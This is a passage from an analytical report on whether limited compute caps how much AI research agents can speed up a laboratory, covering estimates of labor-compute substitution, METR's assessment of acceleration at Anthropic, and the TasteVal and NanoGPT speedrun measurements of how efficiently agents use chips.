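The elasticity of 0.7 that Oberfield and Raval found in US manufacturing is only a stand-in for the elasticity in AI research. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes a passage in which Epoch AI offered it as one example of how inputs complement each other elsewhere in the economy.

In AI research, σ may be higher or lower than 0.7. A machine in a car factory makes roughly the same number of parts whoever designed its schedule, but an hour of chip time can settle an important question or produce nothing useful, depending on who planned the experiment. Skilled labor can therefore do more to make up for a shortage of chips than for a shortage of machines, which suggests a σ above 0.7. However, AI researchers may need much larger experiments every few years to keep learning, while factories don't need machines to grow in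 this way. In that case, σ could be below 0.7.

Similar numbers in newer work are not independent support. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. It takes this value from an economic model of AI automation, and such models generally take their elasticities from estimates for labor and capital across the economy. The paper's σ also measures how well one research task can replace another, not how well labor can replace compute. Tadepalli's own model covers only the inference compute used to run AI researchers and deliberately leaves out experiment compute. Its finding that uncertainty about σ has little effect on the results therefore doesn't mean that substitution between labor and experiment compute is unimportant.

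### Whether small experiments are enough

The choice between the two versions depends on whether a laboratory can find useful improvements in small experiments or has to run larger ones as frontier models grow. Chan and colleagues consider this unresolved. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the frontier, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and more research could improve those extrapolations.

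Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, provide some of the best evidence on this. They tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same score. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested gave a gain of only 7.9 times over the LSTM, the leading design of the early 2010s. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they did not test brought the total to about 76 times, far short of 22,000.

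Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes and found that one improvement, the transformer, became more valuable with scale. This design replaced the LSTM after 2017 and underlies today's language models. Its advantage was 7.9 times at an easy performance target and 29 times at a harder one that took more compute to reach. Extrapolating to the compute typically used to train a notable model in 2023, they estimated the gain from early transformers at 352 times.

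Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and training data, contributed another factor of 3.7 at that scale. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, on a logarithmic scale. By contrast, improvements to the transformer after 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size they tested.

This conflicts with *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000 figure. That study fitted statistical models to published results and found that changes in how performance scales with model size and data had contributed very little to progress. Gundlach and colleagues have the advantage of controlled experiments, but their largest model had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so their figure for 2023 is a very long extrapolation. They also left out training data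 and reinforcement learning, both of which have become more important since.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, most individual improvements show up in small experiments, but most of the total gain came from a few ideas that are worth much more at large scale. A laboratory confined to small experiments could still find many useful ideas, but it would struggle to tell which of them would matter as much as the transformer, because such an idea may look only modestly better than existing methods in a small test, or even worse.

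Some important ideas can be tested without a near-frontier experiment. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage from the trend across several sizes of tiny models. They knew in advance which design to test, whereas a laboratory with hundreds of candidates would not. But testing each candidate at several small sizes uses far less compute than testing it at full size, and doing this well requires skilled labor.

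The history of Chinchilla scaling shows how labor and compute can both solve the same problem. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used experiments on fairly small models to work out how to divide training compute between model size and data, and recommended too little data for the size of the model. Researchers at DeepMind corrected this in 2022. Later work traced the mistake partly to the small models, but also to leaving some parameters out of the count and using a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. Either larger experiments or a more careful analysis of the small ones could expose such an error.

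Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason for caution about the historical record. Laboratories may have found ideas that work best at large scale because they expected to keep growing and so looked for them. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to look for methods that improve small training runs, as some academic groups do. For a recipient willing to do this, σ could be higher than the history of the leading developers implies.

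However, the methods a recipient finds by this route yield smaller gains than those that work at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold over a decade at the smallest scales, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware. A recipient could therefore successfully substitute labor for compute and still fall behind.

### Measuring σ directly

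A laboratory could avoid most of these problems with a randomized trial that assigned different amounts of labor and experiment compute to its research teams and compared their progress. The estimate would then not depend on prices, pay or the one-third ratio. Whitfill and Wu wrote in August 2025 that they planned randomized trials to estimate σ, but no results appear to have been published. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, still listed the experiment among the data they would like laboratories to produce.

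They note that it would be expensive and propose cheaper alternatives. A laboratory could use AI agents in place of additional people, or ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling labor does little to distinguish one value of σ from another. The table shows the CES function's predicted output for a laboratory in balance, relative to its starting output, when labor rises and compute stays the same.

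| σ | Output with twice the labor | Output with ten times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 |

A manager couldn't tell 1.38 times as much progress from 1.41 times, and a trial would need a great many teams to do so. A tenfold change in the ratio of labor to compute would be much more informative. Agents make it easier to increase labor tenfold, but a laboratory could also keep its teams as they are and cut the compute of some to a tenth, which changes the ratio by the same amount in the model. A team in balance would then keep 18% of its output if σ is 0.5, 32% if σ is 1, and 43% if σ is 2.

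Such a trial would still need a good measure of research progress. Short projects might also make labor look like a better substitute for compute than it is over longer periods, since a team can rely on small experiments more easily for a month than for two years. And only a few companies could test whether the resulting ideas worked at the frontier.

The nearest published experiment is *Expenditure horizon* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It compares how much progress people and agents make for the same money. Agents do better on small budgets and people on large ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that, when agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. This is evidence that more agent labor can run into diminishing returns, but the result doesn't show whether labor or compute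 was the limit, because the agents' budget covered both their own inference and the chips for their experiments.

### A range for σ

For a recipient trying to keep up with frontier models, a defensible range for σ is about 0.5 to 1, though this is a judgment rather than a statistical interval. Values near zero are hard to reconcile with how fast laboratories hired and how much researchers can learn from small runs. Values well above 1 require assuming that a useful experiment needs no more compute as frontier models grow, which is doubtful for the ideas that mattered most. The manufacturing figure falls within the range but adds little support for it.

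If a recipient works on smaller models and doesn't need to match the frontier, the raw-compute version is more relevant, and σ could plausibly be as high as 1.5. A negotiator should find out which kind of recipient they are dealing with before choosing a value for σ.

The uplift from agents depends heavily on where σ falls in this range. For the example recipient, which has a tenth of the leader's compute, ten times the labor multiplies the pace of research by 1.1 if σ is 0.5 and by 3.2 if σ is 1.

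Laboratories could narrow the range most easily by disclosing how much compute they use for experiments each year, separately from their final training runs. This would replace the one-third assumption with data. Chan and colleagues already want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems. Laboratories could also check their records of ideas that they tested first in small models and later in large ones. If the small tests usually picked the right ideas, and were as reliable in 2026 as in 2022, the case for a σ near 1 or above would be much stronger. If they became less reliable as models grew, that would support the lower end of the range. A trial with a tenfold change in compute would provide more direct evidence than either, but only a laboratory with compute to spare could run one large enough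 to be informative about frontier research.

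## What acceleration inside Anthropic shows about labor and compute

The price data stop in 2024, when people still did nearly all of the research. Since then, Anthropic's agents have added a great deal of labor within about a year, and outsiders have estimated how much faster the company's models improved as a result.

### METR's assessment

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also shared scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, but the team did not have unrestricted access to its systems. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration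 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

The central estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

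The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of Anthropic's August risk report had a similar central estimate, just below 2.

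METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR also expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months.

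Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. The redactions cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details on bottlenecks, the parts most relevant to labor and compute. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

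### How much labor a doubling takes

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

A model's capability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, any extra progress must come from algorithms. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double, because two-thirds of 2.5 plus the remaining third is 2. If they normally supply half, they must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

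Better algorithms require both labor and experiment compute. Cotra combines the two in a Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights and assumes that experiment compute continues on its previous trend. The rate of algorithmic progress is then proportional to the square root of labor, so making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.

The required uplift to labor also grows over time, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each further improvement takes more work. Anthropic's progress had been fast for months by October 2026, so Cotra puts the uplift needed by then at perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That is worth considerably more than a team of ten, so neither number describes the size of an equivalent team.

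Ryan Greenblatt had made a similar calculation before METR's assessment, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model, and Greenblatt doubted it. His formula for the pace of algorithmic progress is

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here labor means how fast the staff work. Four times the labor gives about 2.15 times the algorithmic progress. If algorithms supply two-thirds of all progress, that gives about 1.75 times the overall progress, and doubling overall progress takes 5.3 times the labor.

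Greenblatt is not confident in the exponents. He finds 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, but also 0.3 for labor and 0.7 for compute. A doubling takes 3.7 times the labor with the first pair and 21 times with the second. Anthropic had claimed that a doubling would require an uplift of about 40 times, roughly ten times what it was observing.

All of Greenblatt's and Cotra's figures assume σ is 1, so they can't show whether chips are a tight limit. The table drops that assumption. It shows how much labor a developer in balance would need to reach various rates of overall progress if its experiment compute stayed on trend and algorithms normally supplied two-thirds of progress.

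| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Labor needed, σ = 0.5 | Labor needed, σ = 0.71 | Labor needed, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 times | 2.6 times | 2.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 4.0 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | impossible | 11 times | 6.3 times |
| 3 times | 4 times | impossible | 117 times | 16 times |

If σ is 0.5, no amount of labor can double overall progress, because the ceiling on algorithmic progress is 2. The AI forecaster Tom Davidson similarly argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that a speedup of about 2 from labor alone rules out strong bottleneck views that some economists hold, though compute could still become a bottleneck later.

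The argument is sound if the doubling is real and labor produced it. But if the acceleration was 1.4 times, the figure METR got using all developers' models, even a σ of 0.5 requires only four times the labor. If Anthropic's researchers also had more chips than they would have had on the old trend, labor was not the only cause.

### Checking the labor figure

The staff's figure of 12 is an informal self-report, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomized trial METR ran in early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Tools have improved a lot since then, but survey answers still depend on the question. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median technical worker estimated that AI had multiplied their speed by 3 but the value of what they produced by only 1.4 to 2.

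Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, started from the fact that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, agents did not help with the other half, and the two kinds of work combine by the Cobb-Douglas formula. Each researcher would then produce 8^0.5, or about 2.83, times as much research.

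The result changes surprisingly little if coding is a poor substitute for other research work. Researchers would then move their time away from coding as it got easier. They could still produce eight times as much code only if agents had made coding far faster, at least 23 times at an elasticity of 0.5, and the hours saved would go into everything else. Kwa gets an uplift between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities from 0.5 to 2. (These describe how coding replaces other thinking, and imply nothing about how labor replaces chips.)

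A bigger worry is how much of the extra code is useful. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Agents may write more lines for the same function, and researchers may ask for tools they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. If AI code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, and agents speed up routine code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls from 2.83 to about 2. An uplift of 1.3 on work other than coding would instead raise it to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

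A controlled trial would be better than either method, and METR has piloted one. It randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). This compares one model with another on one narrow task, so it doesn't measure the total uplift, but it suggests the total is rising quickly.

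Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times the labor is well short of the 10 that Cotra thinks necessary, though it is for the spring, and Anthropic has had better models since. Under Greenblatt's formula, 2.5 times the labor gives 1.66 times the algorithmic progress and only 1.4 times the overall progress. Either labor had risen much further by October, METR's figure of 2 is too high, or something else helped.

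### The chips' share of the gain

The obvious candidate is more chips for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, multiplying labor by k while compute stays fixed multiplies the value of an additional chip by k^0.55. A company that previously had as many chips as it wanted would therefore want more. If the price of chips stays constant, it should keep adding them until its research compute has also grown by a factor of k.

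*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this to METR's finding. If labor and research compute both grow by a factor of k, research speeds up by k^0.55 × k^0.45 = k. On a logarithmic scale, labor contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI, attributing 44% of the total to AI labor and 36% to research compute. The remaining 20% has other causes.

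An increase in research compute would reconcile the numbers in the previous section without a tenfold uplift. If Anthropic's staff became 2.5 times as productive and had 2.5 times the research compute they would otherwise have had, algorithms would improve 2.5 times as fast and overall progress would double. This is only a consistency check, because nobody outside the company knows how much research compute it added.

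METR's public statements don't contradict this. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments take up most of a developer's research compute, and compute for them could have grown faster even if compute for the main training runs did not. METR also found that experiment compute was not about to become a bottleneck, which Tadepalli attributes to Anthropic's ability to get more of it.

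Anthropic can clearly expand its compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending has been growing fourfold each year. But much of that money pays for serving customers. Tadepalli's argument also requires research compute to have risen above its earlier trend, which steady growth does not show.

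Some staff METR interviewed described a change in how they use chips. One said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work, and another described trying many more experiments at once. A third was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", as quoted in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. These accounts seem to describe labor that needs more compute to be useful. The third is also hard to reconcile with METR's finding of no bottleneck, unless the researcher meant that compute was the next limit and the company kept raising it.

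The argument's main weakness is that it assumes a constant price for compute. Extra research chips may come from training runs or from paying customers, and each further chip taken costs more than the last. The table shows the results of Greenblatt's formula when labor rises tenfold and the marginal cost of compute rises with each doubling of research compute.

| Rise in marginal cost per doubling of compute | Increase in research compute | Algorithmic progress | Labor's share of the gain |
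|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 10 times | 55% |
| 1.5 times | 3.1 times | 5.9 times | 72% |
| 2 times | 2.3 times | 5.1 times | 77% |
| 2.5 times | 2.0 times | 4.8 times | 81% |
| 4 times | 1.6 times | 4.4 times | 85% |
| No chips available at any price | 1 time | 3.5 times | 100% |

Tadepalli points out that labor's share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5 times with each doubling, which would be steep. But the claim that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration holds only if the marginal cost is much closer to constant. After 20% of the acceleration is attributed to other causes, labor accounts for less than half of the total only if the marginal cost rises by less than about 15% per doubling. A 50% rise per doubling would already bring labor's part to 57%.

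If labor and compute are complements, more of the credit belongs to chips, because faster researchers then need more of them. Barlark reports that in this case labor's share stays below 75% in Tadepalli's calculation, even if marginal cost quadruples with each doubling. Labor's share might also be higher if Anthropic was slow to move chips to research. For it to reach 80% this way, the company must have made less than a third of the best adjustment, on a logarithmic scale, after a full year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe, because the company presumably thinks about compute allocation every month.

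Labor's share of the gain depends on the exponents as much as on the price. If labor's exponent should be 41%, which is staff's share of Anthropic's research spending, labor's share of the gain at a constant price falls from 55% to 41%.

The dispute is partly about which gains count as caused by AI. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because its agents made them worth buying, then in one sense AI caused the whole gain, and METR's 80% may be right. How the gain is divided between agents and chips hardly matters for Anthropic's own pace, but it matters a great deal for a recipient, because a provider can share its agents without sharing the chips that made them so productive.

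### A recipient that cannot buy more chips

If agents make a developer's researchers ten times as productive, then under Greenblatt's formula its algorithmic progress speeds up tenfold if it also multiplies its research compute by ten. A recipient that gets the same productivity gain but cannot get more chips speeds up by 10^0.55, or about 3.5 times. A negotiator who used Anthropic's experience to forecast the recipient's speedup would overstate it by a factor of 2.8.

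An uplift of 3.5 is still large enough that a provider trying to hold the recipient's program at its current pace would have failed. Greenblatt's alternative labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 give uplifts of 2 and 5, which also assume that σ is 1. With σ at 0.5, the example recipient's uplift was only 1.1.

The tenfold increase also refers to speed. Greenblatt says that making every employee work X times faster is worth much more than hiring X times as many similar employees. An access agreement that limits how many agents a recipient can run may therefore fail to limit most of what the agents add to its research if they keep getting faster and better.

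The recipient's disadvantage grows with time. Kwa notes that compute is currently tripling every year. Under Greenblatt's formula, that growth alone multiplies research input by 3^0.45, or 1.6, after one year and by 2.7 after two. This helps the leading developers keep up their pace as ideas get harder to find. A recipient with a fixed stock of chips gets none of this growth, and its uplift of 3.5 would shrink in practice unless the provider kept supplying better agents.

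All of this is weak evidence about laboratories with little compute. It comes from one company that has many chips and has been adding more. Its research compute probably rose along with its labor, and nobody has published a way to separate their effects. Even a perfect measurement of Anthropic's speedup would only show how useful agents are to researchers who can test ten ideas at once. A laboratory that can test only one of the ten depends much more on the agents' judgment about which to choose.

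Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute. Anthropic could make its own case more informative by publishing figures for the compute it used for research before and after October 2025, which would show whether Tadepalli is right that research compute rose with labor. A comparison of Anthropic's teams would be even more useful. If teams with small compute budgets sped up nearly as much as those with large ones, a shortage of chips would be a poor safeguard.

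Greenblatt's formula also models agents only as faster labor. If agents also halved the chip time per experiment, the recipient's uplift would rise from 3.5 to 4.8.

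## Measuring whether agents get more research from the same chips

An agent that writes a week's code in an hour gives a laboratory more labor, but the experiment still occupies the chips for as long as before. An agent that sees that a run of half the length would settle the same question frees chips for something else. This saving of chip time needs a term of its own:

Y = F(L, B × K)

F is the CES function, with L and K as before. The new term, B, is the experimental efficiency multiplier, which is the experiment compute the laboratory needs for a result without the agents divided by what it needs for the same result with them. B is 1 without agents, and 2 if they halve the chip time per result.

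When ρ is negative and labor grows without limit, output now approaches

(1 − α)^(1/ρ) × B × K

so the ceiling set by K rises in proportion to B. For the example recipient with a tenth of the leader's compute, at ρ = −0.4, a B of 2 raises the limit from 2.3 times its starting output to 4.6 times.

The table compares extra labor with better use of chips for that recipient.

| σ | Uplift from ten times the labor | Uplift from a B of 2 | Uplift from both | Limit with a B of 2 |
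|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.71 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 4.5 | none |

B matters most when extra labor adds least to the recipient's output. If σ is 0.5, ten times the labor raises output by only 9%, while halving the chip time per result raises it by 83%. A provider who thinks agents are safe to offer because σ is low is also assuming that B will stay close to 1.

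Labor and B overlap because researchers with more time also design better experiments. Past estimates of σ already include whatever chip time laboratories saved by hiring more people. B should therefore include only the savings that the recipient could not have made by hiring more staff. Otherwise, the calculation counts the same benefit twice. Jaffe and Sherburn had to make a similar assumption when they put their TasteVal results into Cunningham and colleagues' economic model.

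### Where the savings could come from

Suppose a laboratory makes 100 runs of 100 chip-hours each. Bugs spoil 20 of them, which the staff have to repeat. Another 40 test ideas that don't work, and 40 yield an improvement. Each improvement takes 250 chip-hours on average. If agents catch the bugs beforehand and stop the failures a quarter of the way through, the same 40 improvements take 5,000 chip-hours instead of 10,000, and B is 2. If agents could predict the failures without running them, B would be 2.5. To raise B further, the laboratory would have to test at a smaller scale or choose better ideas.

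Mistakes reduce the saving. If the agents also stop ten of the 40 good runs, the laboratory gets 30 improvements for 4,250 chip-hours, and B falls from 2 to about 1.8.

The researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed about how much better laboratories could get at choosing experiments. One guessed that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so agents that picked more of the valuable ones could multiply a laboratory's results. Another thought that good researchers already choose well, that past experiments are a limited guide to future ones, and that noise in the results caps how well anyone can choose.

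The interviewees agreed more about how much compute could be saved by avoiding bugs. They expected the largest savings in areas such as reinforcement learning, where code fails more often, and small savings in large runs, because researchers usually test the code on small models first. Estimates of the gain from allocating chips better within a company ranged from almost none, because companies already manage their large runs carefully, to large, because executives and teams communicate badly. The researcher who expected a large gain also suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that companies run anyway.

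One interviewee thought that talent limits fine-tuning more than chips do, so extra agents could produce many more specialized models.

Forethought found its interviewees through existing professional contacts, and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress.

### How TasteVal measures B

TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, comes close to measuring B directly. On each of its eight tasks, a human expert or a model acts as the researcher, with 40 hours of computing on one H100 and a limit of 120 hours of elapsed time. The researcher describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, writes all the code, runs the experiment and reports the numbers. This separates skill at designing experiments from skill at programming.

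Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models cannot train on them, but they published one they did not use. In that task, the researcher must choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from about 5 billion in nine languages. A small language model then trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well the model predicts unseen text. The tasks they did use also cover fine-tuning, modeling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts.

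The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two attempted each task, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The baseline is the best attempt on each task, so it is stronger than a typical expert's attempt.

To calculate B, Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower of the model's and the expert's final scores and compare the chip time each needed to reach it. If a model takes 20 hours to reach the score the expert ends with after 40 hours, its B is 2. They ran each of 20 models six times per task and averaged the results. The table gives results for some of the models, with 95% intervals. The last column compares scores after the full 40 hours, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

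| Model | B relative to the best expert | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.59 (0.33 to 1.49) | 0.89 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 (0.31 to 0.71) | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
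| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |

The intervals are wide mainly because B often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure. B doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

Final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, B rose eightfold but the final score rose by only 63%. Both can be true because scores improve more slowly as a run goes on, so a small lead in score can be worth many hours of chip time. Still, the gain in final scores is less impressive for a recipient who wants much better results rather than the same results sooner.

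GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, both from Chinese developers, are below the expert baseline. A recipient with only these models and a few excellent researchers would probably do better to let the researchers design the experiments, so access to Opus 5.5 would add a capability it lacks. The advantage may be brief, because at one doubling every three months, the gap between GLM 5.3 and Opus 5.5 is about six months of progress.

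A recipient's own B could also differ from 2.3 for reasons unrelated to its chips. Agents would save it more if its staff are weaker than the best expert on each task, and less if its staff already use AI to plan experiments. TasteVal also does not test staff and agents working together, as they would at a recipient.

### What makes the models efficient

The best models still waste chip time that careful researchers would save. In the strongest human attempts, experts first measured how much scores vary by chance, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely abandoned an idea midway. Experts canceled more than five experiments per run in the best human attempts, while Opus 5.5 canceled fewer than two.

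More thinking between experiments seems to help. Opus 5.0 had a B of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then required it to produce at least 200,000 tokens before it could wait for an experiment, unless the experiment finished first. This raised B by another 38% and total cost by 53%, though the interval for the change in B (0.86 to 2.18 times) includes no improvement. The model began writing down numerical predictions and conditions for ending a run early, and it canceled more than twice as many experiments.

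In an access agreement, the recipient would in effect be using the provider's inference compute to save its own experiment compute.

An agent that could reliably predict results would not need to run many experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models predict results, using 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. Each model was given a description of an experiment and the scores before it, and had to predict the next score. Using the last score as the prediction gives an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation in training and scoring makes an error below about 0.21 unattainable. Models have closed about half of the gap between those two errors. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by about October 2030.

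This improvement has been gradual since GPT-4 Turbo, so better prediction alone probably doesn't explain why B started to double every three months.

### What TasteVal leaves out

Every TasteVal task has a clear score that usually takes less than ten minutes to calculate, but frontier researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress and then find out whether it was a good one. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the validation data from two models on four tasks. Opus 5.0's B fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

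Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had seen the scoring rule. But if B does halve when goals are unclear, an agent with a measured B of 2.3 would save the recipient very little chip time on such work.

Another limitation is that each researcher worked on one chip, running one experiment at a time, and could learn from each experiment before designing the next. A B of 2 therefore means the same score in half the time on the same chip, not necessarily the same score with half as many chips. A laboratory with 1,000 chips runs many experiments side by side, and its researchers cannot use the results of one experiment to design another that starts at the same time. Jaffe and Sherburn think B for parallel work is likely to be growing faster than B for serial work, but they did not measure it.

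No model invented a new method on TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 classify 540 final submissions by novelty, and all of them tuned, combined or modified existing techniques. About 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs contained no new methods either. The human experts also invented none under the same conditions, so the short tasks may explain this as much as the models' abilities do. Either way, TasteVal measures how efficiently agents can find fairly ordinary improvements.

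The tasks also don't test how well agents choose research problems. This matters a great deal to a laboratory with few chips, because efficient experiments on the wrong question still waste its compute. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty et al. (2026) tested a more open-ended skill by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Their colleagues considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

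Separating the researcher from the coding agent seems to matter less. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs, its B was 0.80 instead of 0.84, a difference well within the margin of error.

### When agents have plenty of chips

Agents look much less compute-efficient in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026) classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. Four records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and none of these contains a deep new idea. One agent did find a bug that people had missed for months, in which the compiled code silently ignored a setting.

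These records show only the successes. Nobody has disclosed how many failed attempts lay behind the four or how much chip time they took.

In its later *Expenditure horizon* experiment, METR ran the agents itself. It gave each one 32 H100s for up to five days, with a budget of up to $10,000 for inference and chips. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. When METR rechecked the results, it found that Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, roughly what one or two human contributions achieve. The contest's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5, for example, tried about 650 variants, most of them small changes to a few settings.

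Two leading human contributors told METR that they had each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips. By their own count, they set 26 records between them, at roughly $170 to $500 of chip time per record. The agents used thousands of dollars of chip time for one or two contributions. The agents' B was probably far below 1 in this setting.

That comparison is unfair to the agents in some respects. METR calls its own setup "likely inefficient", because the agents had constant access to all 32 chips and little reason to save any. They also started from code that people had been improving for almost two years, so the easy gains were gone. Opus 4.8 came close to the best experts on TasteVal, which uses fresh tasks and a fixed allowance of chip time. Agents may use chips carefully only when their budget is tight, as it would be for a recipient with little compute. But a recipient trying to improve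 on the best existing methods would also find few easy gains left, as METR's agents did.

Larger experiments with agents also used a lot of chip time to produce gains. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents spent two weeks in May trying to reduce the number of training steps in a related contest. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, 350 times the allowance for a TasteVal run. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

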